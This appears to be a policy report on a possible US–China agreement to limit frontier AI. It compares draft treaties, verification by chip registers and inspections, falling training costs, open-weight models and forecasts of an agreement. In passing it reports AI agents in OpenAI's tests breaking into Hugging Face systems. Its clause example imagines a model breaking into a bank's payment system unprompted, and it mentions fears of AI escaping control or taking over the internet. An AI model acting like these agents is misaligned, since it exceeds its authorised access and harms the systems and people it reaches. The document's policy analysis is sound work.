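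A substantive AI agreement must include both the United States and China. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows the difficulty of proceeding without the major powers, since no country that has such weapons has joined it. The Montreal Protocol pressured countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Similar restrictions would be harder to impose in AI, because most countries depend on American or Chinese models and would hurt themselves by refusing them.

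Some smaller countries do control things that both powers need. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands. Daley expects any real monitoring system to need help from other countries that host chips and data centres. These governments could begin by keeping reliable records of where large numbers of chips go, although China would object if only its own purchases were tracked.

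They could also work on verification before the two powers are ready to use it. In 1976 Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed an international group of scientists to study how to detect nuclear tests. The group spent two decades developing and testing methods that were later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles and could start with unofficial exercises, which would not require either government to trust the other or sign anything.

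## Drafting AI agreements before a crisis

Scientists had about twenty years to try out methods of detecting nuclear tests before a treaty depended on them. After a serious AI incident, governments might have a few months before attention moves on. They could sign an agreement in that time only if several things already existed.

| What governments need | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
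|---|---|---|
| A text | Several drafts by researchers | A draft that the United States or China has publicly adopted |
| Tested verification | Ordinary inspections, and designs for less intrusive methods | A publicly known joint trial by the two countries |
| A forum | The American–Chinese AI dialogue | A body that can receive reports and send inspectors |
| Officials who know each other | Contacts made in trade talks | Regular contact between the people who would run inspections |
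| A legal route at home | The usual routes for treaties and executive agreements | A settled answer on whether an American limit on training needs Congress |

The official contacts are fairly narrow, because the September dialogue on AI was part of trade talks. Trade officials can get a message to their leaders quickly, but they are probably the wrong people to decide how inspectors should count chips. Washington and Beijing have also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Associated Press. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get used to talking before the first AI crisis, because otherwise officials might have to judge an alarming message from someone they have never met.

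### What inspectors could do now

Verification will probably take longest to prepare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Most other methods need years of research, but two are closer to ready.

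The first limits the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model only need to send out its answers. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but give the group a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

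The second method adds a tamper-resistant processor that compares a chip's activity with what its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

They also point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could therefore check an agreement signed next month if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Research done now would give them less intrusive options, which a government that would refuse inspectors might accept.

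### Three proposals compared

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the first full draft treaties for limiting AI. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Finke makes recommendations about how an agreement should end.

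| | Miotti | MIRI | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10²⁴ calculations, regulation above 10²¹ | Ban above 10²⁴, approval and monitoring above 10²² | A cap that rises in stages |
| Members | Any two states can bring it into force | Led by the United States and China, open to others | China and the members of NATO |
| Checks | States report their own hardware and negotiate inspections later | Chip register, resident inspectors, short-notice inspections and national intelligence | Not specified |
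| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice to leave | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |

The two bans set the same limit but treat existing models differently. Miotti's treaty prohibits developing, possessing or using any system above the limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 such models, and anyone can download some of them. The MIRI agreement lets people keep using existing models but restricts further training of them.

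The drafts also count calculations differently. Miotti defines them as 32-bit operations, but developers now mostly train with shorter numbers that take less computing, so a company could argue that its 16-bit operations don't count. The MIRI agreement closes this loophole by counting the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

To enforce its limit, the MIRI agreement regulates chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, could perform 10²⁴ calculations in under three hours. Sixteen H100s would need about two years. The draft therefore requires owners of anything larger than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would register the largest clusters first:

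- on day 1, clusters above 10,000 H100s;
- by day 10, those above 1,000;
- by day 100, those above 100;
- by the end of the second year, all the rest above 16.

Most AI chips are in a few very large facilities, so the first two steps would cover much of the world's computing power.

The weakest point is who decides on inspections. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after an executive council has approved the inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Each country's intelligence agencies would still be watching the other, and a refusal would look bad. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published with MIRI's 2025 book on superintelligence, avoids this problem by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. But the two powers might never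 accept a council that could outvote them.

Each draft also favours one side when members disagree about whether to continue. The MIRI agreement lasts until its council decides otherwise, so one cautious government could keep the limits in place. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would spend the first five years proposing conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years, but that would also require agreement, so a government that wanted to resume could refuse.

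A country leaving the MIRI agreement would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters during the 12-month notice period. This would protect the remaining members, but it might also stop a cautious government from joining. Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements.

### Signing the parts separately

Negotiators can divide a long draft into modules that governments sign one at a time. The MIRI researchers expect their own draft to be split this way. They note that separate treaties created the IAEA, restricted the spread of nuclear weapons and cut the superpowers' arsenals.

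They also sketch a possible sequence, in which the United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Next, the two countries would set up secure channels, tell each other every year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. Third, they would limit training and test methods for checking those limits. They have started on the first two stages, with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the planned incident channel.

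Some modules of an agreement depend on others. A promise to give notice of large training runs is useful on its own, but a cap on training would be of little use without a register of chips, because neither side would know where to look for violations. It would therefore be sensible to finish drafting the register before the cap.

Governments may sign the easy modules and then stop, as they did for years after the Chernobyl conventions. To reduce that risk, negotiators could set a date for the next module when they finish the first, as the Vienna conference on ozone did.

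### Commitments that wait for an event

Governments can also agree now on what they will do if a particular event happens. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, recommends a conditional treaty. Such a treaty lets people who disagree about the danger sign the same text. An official who thinks AI will never escape human control gives up very little by promising to stop training if it does.

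A conditional clause between two countries might read:

> 1. A Party that has reason to suspect that an AI system under its jurisdiction entered a computer system without permission, and without a person's instruction, shall notify the other Party within 36 hours.
> 2. If such an entry stops a hospital network, payment system or power supply for more than six hours, both Parties shall suspend all training runs above 10²⁶ calculations for 60 days.
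> 3. If the Parties disagree about whether paragraph 2 applies, the suspension shall begin at once. A panel of six experts, three named in advance by each Party, shall report within 14 days. The suspension shall end early if four of them find that paragraph 2 does not apply.

Suppose Norland and Sudland have signed this clause. A criminal in a third country downloads a model made in Sudland, runs it on rented computers in Norland and tells it to make money. Without being told to, the model breaks into a bank's payment system. The bank shuts the system down to remove the intruder, and card payments fail for nine hours.

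The clause doesn't settle who has to report this. The computers are in Norland and the developer is in Sudland, so each government could wait for the other. It is also unclear whether the criminal's request counts as an instruction, since it was for money and not for a break-in. The bank, not the model, switched off the payments.

Under paragraph 3, training stops at once, and if the experts split three to three along national lines, it stays stopped for the full 60 days. If the clause had required four votes to start a suspension, the same split would have prevented one. Similarly, under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, though Iran, Russia and China disputed their right to do so.

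Better wording would help with some of these problems. The clause could make the country where the computers are located responsible for reporting, and could cover any break-in where no person approved the individual steps. But the second change would also cover a lot of ordinary crime. Finke cites a count of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. A loose test is fine for a warning, which causes little disruption, but a suspension needs a much stricter one.

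The Hugging Face breach shows another gap in the clause. OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until eight days after its agents first broke in. The 36 hours start only when a government has reason to suspect something, so a government that never asks its companies for information would never be late. The clause would work only if each country also required its companies to report quickly.

Someone could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke raises this problem for agreements that would keep limits in place until incidents stop, and it applies here too. A company that had fallen behind, or a country outside the agreement, might gain from a two-month suspension of the leaders. The panel would need the power to end a suspension if it found evidence of sabotage.

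### The first month after an incident

Some advocates of limits want written plans for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month after a serious incident. The plans would name who drafts a public explanation, who briefs ministers, which experts speak in support and whom to contact abroad. The draft treaties add deadlines for governments. MIRI's text, for example, gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. The work could be divided like this:

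| Period | Governments | Advocates of limits |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Stop the system, preserve its records, warn other governments and acknowledge their questions | Explain what is known and brief officials |
| First week | Give other governments a written account and let investigators in | Put forward one specific proposal and answer the bad ones |
| First month | Decide whether to keep any emergency limits and whether to open negotiations | Work with counterparts abroad and correct earlier mistakes |

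Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

Advocates worry that a frightened government might respond to a crisis by starting a secret programme of its own. But if advocates rush to explain the crisis, they may get the facts wrong. Anyone who had confidently explained the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of its announcement would have been guessing, because OpenAI had not yet traced the breach to its own tests. It would be safer to prepare several explanations and say which facts are still missing.

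Governments have more basic work to do, such as making clear who will staff the American–Chinese channel. Miotti's treaty would require each country to rehearse its emergency plan regularly, for instance by stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. Governments could start these exercises without a treaty, and would learn from them that a company can cut off access to a model on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

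### Whether prepared drafts would help

Drafts can fit the last crisis better than the next one. The MIRI agreement mainly restricts training, but OpenAI's agents had already been trained when they broke into Hugging Face. If governments had signed the agreement the next day, similar agents could have kept running, although companies could not have built much stronger ones. The MIRI researchers recognised in 2025 that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement must also control how people use it, which would require more invasive checks. Falling training costs will also outdate any fixed compute threshold. Other parts of a draft should last longer, such as the rules for protecting a company's secrets during an inspection, because they depend much less on which model the company is training.

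A more serious objection is that frightened governments might accept powers they would normally reject. Under the MIRI agreement, a member could use cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. The United States and China, acting together, could also amend the text for every other member. It is hard to see why India or France would accept that.

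The MIRI researchers answer the general worry about authoritarian power by arguing that whoever built a superintelligence they could control would have far more of it. This argument persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely and fairly near, and anyone who doubts that will see real powers granted against a speculative danger. An expiry date such as Finke's would limit the damage from a mistake. Publishing drafts early also helps, because legislators are more likely to notice an alarming provision in a text that lawyers have argued about for a year than in one that arrives during a crisis.

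Another risk is that the only proposal ready will be a bad one. After an AI disaster, a large company might offer a licensing scheme that shuts out its competitors, or a defence ministry might ask for a crash programme. This is a reason to have better drafts ready, and for their authors to let hostile readers test them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says its authors are "not well-versed in international law". Miotti's text refers to a "FLIP threshold", apparently a misprint for FLOP, the usual unit for counting calculations. Lawyers would easily catch that, but finding a loophole like the one for 16-bit operations takes more effort.

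Governments may ignore all of this work. Government experts wrote the IAEA guidelines that sped up the Chernobyl conventions, working through an agency to which the main parties already belonged. No AI draft has that standing, and the MIRI researchers accept that the political will for their draft does not yet exist. Miotti proposed an AI hotline almost three years before the United States and China agreed on a channel, but hotlines are an old idea, and there is no public sign that his draft influenced either government.

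Advocates would probably do better to find a government willing to sponsor one module than to finish another complete treaty. For example, a country with large data centres could invite American and Chinese experts to practise counting chips there. Both powers would discover flaws in the procedure without having to endorse a draft or admit inspectors to their own sites.

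## Whether the chance of an agreement is shrinking

Finding a sponsor for one module and practising inspections could take years. Some advocates of limits doubt that governments have that long, and say the window is closing. They can mean three different things:

- An agreement will become harder to enforce, because governments will lose the ability to check what others are training.
- An agreement will become harder to reach, because more people and institutions will depend on AI.
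- An agreement will come too late, because someone will already have built or released the system it was meant to prevent.

Some of these may be true at a given time while others are not. After a disaster, for example, governments might be more eager than ever to sign an agreement but no longer able to enforce it.

### Whether governments will lose track of the chips

The technical argument has three premises:

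1. Companies can train frontier AI only with chips from a few factories, gathered in large data centres.
2. This concentration will fade.
3. Once it has faded, governments will be unable to check a limit on training.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a careful version of this argument. Barnett is one of the four MIRI researchers who drafted the agreement to halt superintelligence, so he has a stake in the claim that limits are urgent. Few people dispute that the industry is concentrated today.

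Barnett expects the concentration to fade for several reasons. Smugglers move chips without leaving sales records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Developers are also learning to train one model across many sites, and better methods reduce the number of chips they need.

Frontier AI development shows little sign of spreading to more developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to the amount of computing used. But it also found that major developers came to need only one-fiftieth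 as much computing to reach the same modest test score.

The best AI system at any given time will probably still need an enormous data centre, but the number of chips needed to match an earlier system will keep falling. Governments could go on watching the largest sites if they mainly want to slow the race, but they would have to watch ever smaller ones to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands.

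The third premise is slightly too strong, because governments could still use cruder checks. The last resort Barnett describes is for each country to switch off its AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. This would also shut down harmless AI systems, so governments would agree to it only if they were very frightened.

### What falling training costs do to a threshold

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ calculations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The time until a system that takes 10²⁶ calculations today takes only 10²⁴ is then

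ln(100) / ln(r) years.

If r is 3, this comes to 4.2 years. That rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best estimate of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a rate of 16 to 60 for recent models and forecast about 20 for the following year.

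| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ | Needed in two years for what takes 10²⁶ now |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 10²⁴ |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 4 × 10²² |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a fixed ban on training above 10²⁴ calculations, as in two of the draft treaties, would no longer stop anyone from training models equal to today's largest after two years. To keep the same systems out of reach, the parties would have to lower the threshold tenfold every year and also register smaller groups of chips. If a system that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today took 10²³ next year, the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered could train it in about ten weeks instead of two years.

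Two real models show how quickly this can happen. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability but took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times fewer. However, Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, and Grok 4 was probably inefficient, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher than either model with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

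Training costs might fall more slowly under a treaty. Developers save a lot of computing by training small models on the output of larger ones, and they would have fewer new large models to copy. Some improvements also help much more at large scale. In one set of experiments described by Epoch AI, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computing than an older one in tiny training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if all progress worked this way, capabilities would eventually stagnate once developers stopped adding computing. A cap on computing would then also slow the improvements in methods that threaten to undermine the cap. Nobody has tested this at the scale of frontier models, so negotiators would be unwise to rely on such a slowdown. They could instead include a yearly review of the threshold in the treaty.

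### How far open models trail

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The gap between these models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how long only a few companies have a new capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. The gap is wider on some dangerous skills. In tests of hacking ability reported in October, open models were six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can't prepare their models for questions they have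 never seen.

The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In June 2026, Dborin extended a trend line in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* to predict that the gap would vanish on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured it at 93 days on that day.

Even if the gap between leading models and open ones stays constant, it leaves little time for an agreement. If a leading company builds a model with a dangerous ability, an open model might match it three to ten months later. Of the five disasters that led to binding rules, only Chernobyl led to them within ten months. Nobody can recall an open model, and Barnett points out that a system trained on 10,000 or even 100,000 chips can run on a few. Governments would then have to monitor how people use small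 computers, which is far harder than monitoring who trains large models.

Keeping the model secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers make many copies of a model during training and no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. An agreement meant to prevent a particular system therefore has to come before anyone trains it, though a later agreement could still prevent something worse.

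### Automated research as a deadline

AI systems are taking over more of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are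 included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

Automated research could set a deadline for an agreement. It could speed up the decline in the computation needed to train a given system. If that amount were falling tenfold a year and the pace doubled, it would fall a hundredfold a year, and a system that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train would take 10²⁴ a year later. Automated research would also make research much harder to restrict. Barnett notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier today, so governments could keep track of them and interview them about their work. They couldn't do the same with thousands of copies of a model. A limit on training also wouldn't stop these copies, because they would already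 be trained.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's findings that AI might become fully able to improve itself in less than a year, although he calls the extrapolation naive. There are reasons to expect this to take longer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report arguing that even millions of automated researchers could be held up by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. They would also need computing power for experiments.

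Nobody can say when this deadline will fall, and governments may pass it without noticing. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If experts with unusual access disagree months afterwards about whether a threshold has been crossed, two rival governments are unlikely to agree on one in advance.

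### Whether AI is becoming too entrenched to limit

The political argument that the chance of an agreement is shrinking begins with the money invested in AI. A record third of American wealth now depends on shares tied to AI, according to Axios. Investors in these shares are paying for systems that don't exist yet, so a limit on training would hurt them even if every current product stayed on sale. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby harder as they grow, and cites a case in which one apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

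Armed forces are also coming to rely on AI. Even the Shenzhen talk of human involvement in military decisions assumes that armies will use it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how that involvement would work. As a country keeps more AI chips at secret bases, inspectors would need to see more there, and the country would be less willing to let them.

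Everyday dependence on AI is a weaker obstacle. Barnett thinks people may resist limits because they use AI at work or have grown attached to an AI companion. But the MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models, so most of them would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. They might object more once another country had better models.

Political obstacles can also disappear. Barnett classifies company influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, dependence on AI as hard to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A fall in share prices could reduce the companies' influence over politicians within weeks, though it might also make governments more protective of the industry.

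### Why the chance could be growing

Industry leaders now say things they would not have said in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He now wants companies to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that OpenAI helped word the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Public opinion is a weaker reason for optimism, since the large majority who think AI is moving too fast barely grew during 2026.

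This support has limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. It also supports keeping the chip controls that China objects to.

Verification is improving too, though slowly. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei says a White House accord encourages other companies to do the same. METR's study shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive research and publish a conclusion without revealing the details. But a rival government would be very unlikely to let the company decide what to leave out. Barnett thinks chip-monitoring devices still have to advance beyond prototypes before they could withstand a hostile state.

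The United States and China also have an AI dialogue and a planned incident channel, neither of which existed a year ago. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit where they were announced, but officials now have a place to raise proposals.

The chance of an agreement can therefore grow while enforcement gets harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over three years the chance of both governments being willing to sign rises from 5 to 20 per cent, while the chance that they could check compliance with a limit falls from 90 to 40 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of an enforceable agreement rises from 4.5 to 8 per cent. It would start to fall if willingness then levelled off and enforcement kept getting harder. Governments can slow the loss of their ability to check compliance without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Barnett suggests that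 they register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning it.

### Deadlines that pass

In October 2009 Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, said that negotiators had fewer than 50 days to agree on a climate treaty in Copenhagen, and that no later agreement could undo the damage if they failed. They did not produce a binding treaty, but governments reached the Paris Agreement six years later, so the political opportunity had not gone for good. Brown was right about the damage, though, because the emissions from those six years are still warming the planet.

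The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Less than four weeks remain, and no such agreement is in sight. The call does not say that the window will close on 31 December, but many readers will take it that way, and anyone who wants to dismiss the next appeal will be able to quote this one.

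Amodei also gave a timeline when he worried in September that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. If nothing like that happens by September 2027, the public will find it hard to tell whether the fear was exaggerated, companies improved their safeguards, or no capable swarm happened to misbehave.

Repeated warnings still seem to have an effect inside the industry, where people who rejected the 2023 letter now issue warnings of their own. They may have less effect on outsiders who can't judge the evidence. Barnett's advice to act early because nobody can see the point of no return is reasonable, but he could have given it in any year, so a minister can't use it to decide whether this year is different. Warnings would be more useful if the people giving them named something officials can observe, such as an open model that can carry out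 a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and explained which kind of limit would stop working once it appeared.

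## Forecasts of when a substantive agreement could arrive

A forecast with a number and a deadline is easier to check than a warning that time is running out. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit, adds "Don't count them out either". A reader could take that to mean a 5 or a 45 per cent chance. Forecasting websites give exact figures, but few of their questions are about a substantive AI agreement.

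### What forecasters were asked

Metaculus combines volunteers' estimates. On two other sites, people bet on events, using play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket. If a bet that pays $1 costs 9 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 9 per cent.

The wording of a forecasting question makes a large difference. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* lists two questions about the same kind of treaty, one on whether the United States and China will sign it and the other on whether they will be party to it. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has much stricter conditions.

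| Question | Deadline | Probability | Date read | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development" | Before 2029 | 9% | 4 June 2026 | 144 |
| Metaculus: "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed" | Before 2030 | 5% | 5 June 2026 | 110 |
| Metaculus: both are "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | 2030 | 16% | October 2025 | 22 |
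| Metaculus: both have signed such a treaty | Before 2030 | 26% | 2025 | 26 |
| Manifold: an enforced moratorium on frontier AGI development | Before 2034 | 23% | March 2026 | 9 |

The second question allows a year longer than the first but has a lower probability, probably because a treaty is harder to get than an agreement. The gap between 26 and 16 per cent also makes sense, since governments can sign a treaty and never ratify it. But only about two dozen people answered each of those two questions, so a few new forecasters could change the figures a lot. In January 2025, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 per cent chance of signature.

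None of these questions quite matches a substantive agreement. The first two mention a limit but not verification, and a treaty that only monitored AI could satisfy the next two. Manifold's moratorium comes closest, because it must be binding or enforced and must either halt training above a threshold or strictly limit computing or capabilities. To qualify, it must be adopted either by the United States, China, the European Union and Britain together, or by some of them who commit to enforcing it on everyone else. An American-led coalition that threatened China could therefore qualify, while a deal between only the United States and China might not.

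The two Metaculus questions with over a hundred forecasters are the best guide available, and their forecasts suggest a chance well below one in ten for a strict version of such an agreement. These forecasts predate the Hugging Face breach and the incident channel, so the current figures may differ.

### Dialogues, declarations and treaties

Looser questions generally get higher probabilities. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 34 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign an AI development treaty using monitoring built into hardware by 2030. A non-binding treaty would count, though the question otherwise sounds stricter than those on Metaculus. Another Manifold question asked whether the two governments would issue a joint statement on a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027. Near-identical statements published within 24 hours of each other would also count. That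 question stood at 25 per cent, but this was only the starting probability, as nobody had traded on it yet.

Even a forecasting question about a dialogue can be hard to resolve. Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* let people bet on whether the Trump administration would announce an AI safety channel with China by 22 May 2026. The announcement had to be of a "communication channel, dialogue, or alternative formal communication mechanism", not just a plan to negotiate one. The implied probability fell from 47 per cent on 13 May, as Trump's visit to Beijing began, to 8 per cent on 18 May, after it had ended.

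The next day, China announced the planned government talks on AI. Bessent had called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. This is enough to say that the two countries had agreed to talk, though someone who required a definitive announcement from Washington could reasonably say they had not. People would have far more to argue over if the question were about limits on training, including what counts as a limit.

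### How long past treaties took

Another way to forecast is to look at how long similar negotiations have lasted. The table covers eight treaties in which rivals accepted a limit and had some way of checking it. Durations run from the start of formal talks.

| Treaty | Talks opened | Signed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 |
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1958 | December 1959 | 18 |
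| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 30 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | 32 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 58 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 73 |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 109 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | 154 |

The median is 45 months. The fastest case, New START, is a poor model for an AI agreement because it replaced an expiring treaty between two countries that had been inspecting each other's missiles for years.

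The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took almost 13 years to negotiate, is probably the closest parallel. It bans chemical weapons, but ordinary factories make many of the ingredients, so negotiators had to work out how foreign inspectors could enter private companies without stealing their secrets. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections almost anywhere. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry about what inspectors might see at home. The final text lets governments shield sensitive equipment during these inspections.

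The talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention continued for years after a mass killing with the weapons it would ban. In March 1988, Iraqi forces killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The following January, 149 states condemned chemical weapons at a conference in Paris, but another four years passed before governments signed the convention. It entered into force in April 1997, 17 years after the talks began.

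These eight cases make treaties look quicker than they are, because all of them ended in a signature. By contrast, negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The convention still has no such system.

The disasters described earlier led to agreements in 5 to 32 months, less time than most of these arms control talks took. But none of those agreements limited military power, which an AI treaty might do.

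### A simple model of triggers and agreements

A forecast for the end of 2030 needs three inputs: how often triggers occur, how likely each one is to lead to an agreement, and how long the agreement takes. Suppose that triggers arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, that each has a chance p of leading to an agreement, and that governments need L years to reach it. Over T years, only triggers in the first T − L years can produce an agreement in time. The probability of at least one agreement is then

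1 − e^(−λ × p × (T − L)).

From the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, T = 4. This example uses illustrative inputs, not estimates: 0.3 triggers a year, a 10 per cent chance that each leads to an agreement, and a lag of 18 months. Only triggers before the middle of 2029 count, so the exponent is 0.3 × 0.1 × 2.5, or 0.075, and the probability of an agreement by the end of 2030 is about 7 per cent. The next table changes one input at a time.

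| Change | Probability of an agreement by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| No change | 7% |
| 0.6 triggers a year | 14% |
| 20% chance per trigger | 14% |
| 40% chance per trigger | 26% |
| Every trigger leads to an agreement | 53% |
| Lag of 9 months | 9% |
| Lag of 36 months | 3% |
| Lag of 45 months, the median for the eight treaties | Under 1% |

Doubling the number of triggers has the same effect on the forecast as doubling the chance that each one succeeds. In practice the chance of success matters more, because it is harder to estimate and preparation can change it. Increasing it from 1 to 40 per cent would raise the forecast from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. The two inputs are also connected, because counting every alarming AI incident as a trigger increases the number of triggers but should lower the share that succeed.

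Halving the lag adds only about two percentage points, but a long lag lowers the probability much more. If an agreement takes 45 months, even a 40 per cent chance per trigger gives a probability of only 3 per cent, because almost any trigger would come too late.

Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an agreement between June 2026 and the end of 2028 at 9 per cent. Under the same formula, with 0.3 triggers a year and an 18-month lag, this implies that each trigger has a 29 per cent chance of success. The 5 per cent forecast for a treaty before 2030 implies only 8 per cent. The first forecast may be higher because forecasters had looser agreements in mind, or expected some to arrive without a trigger.

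The model leaves out that second route, although the Antarctic Treaty shows it exists. If governments also had a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a successful negotiation in quiet times, the result would rise from 7 to nearly 10 per cent. The model also treats every year alike, but elections and party congresses will make some years better than others. It assumes that each trigger is independent, so it can't represent the public getting used to AI incidents, or two governments growing more worried with each one.

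### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

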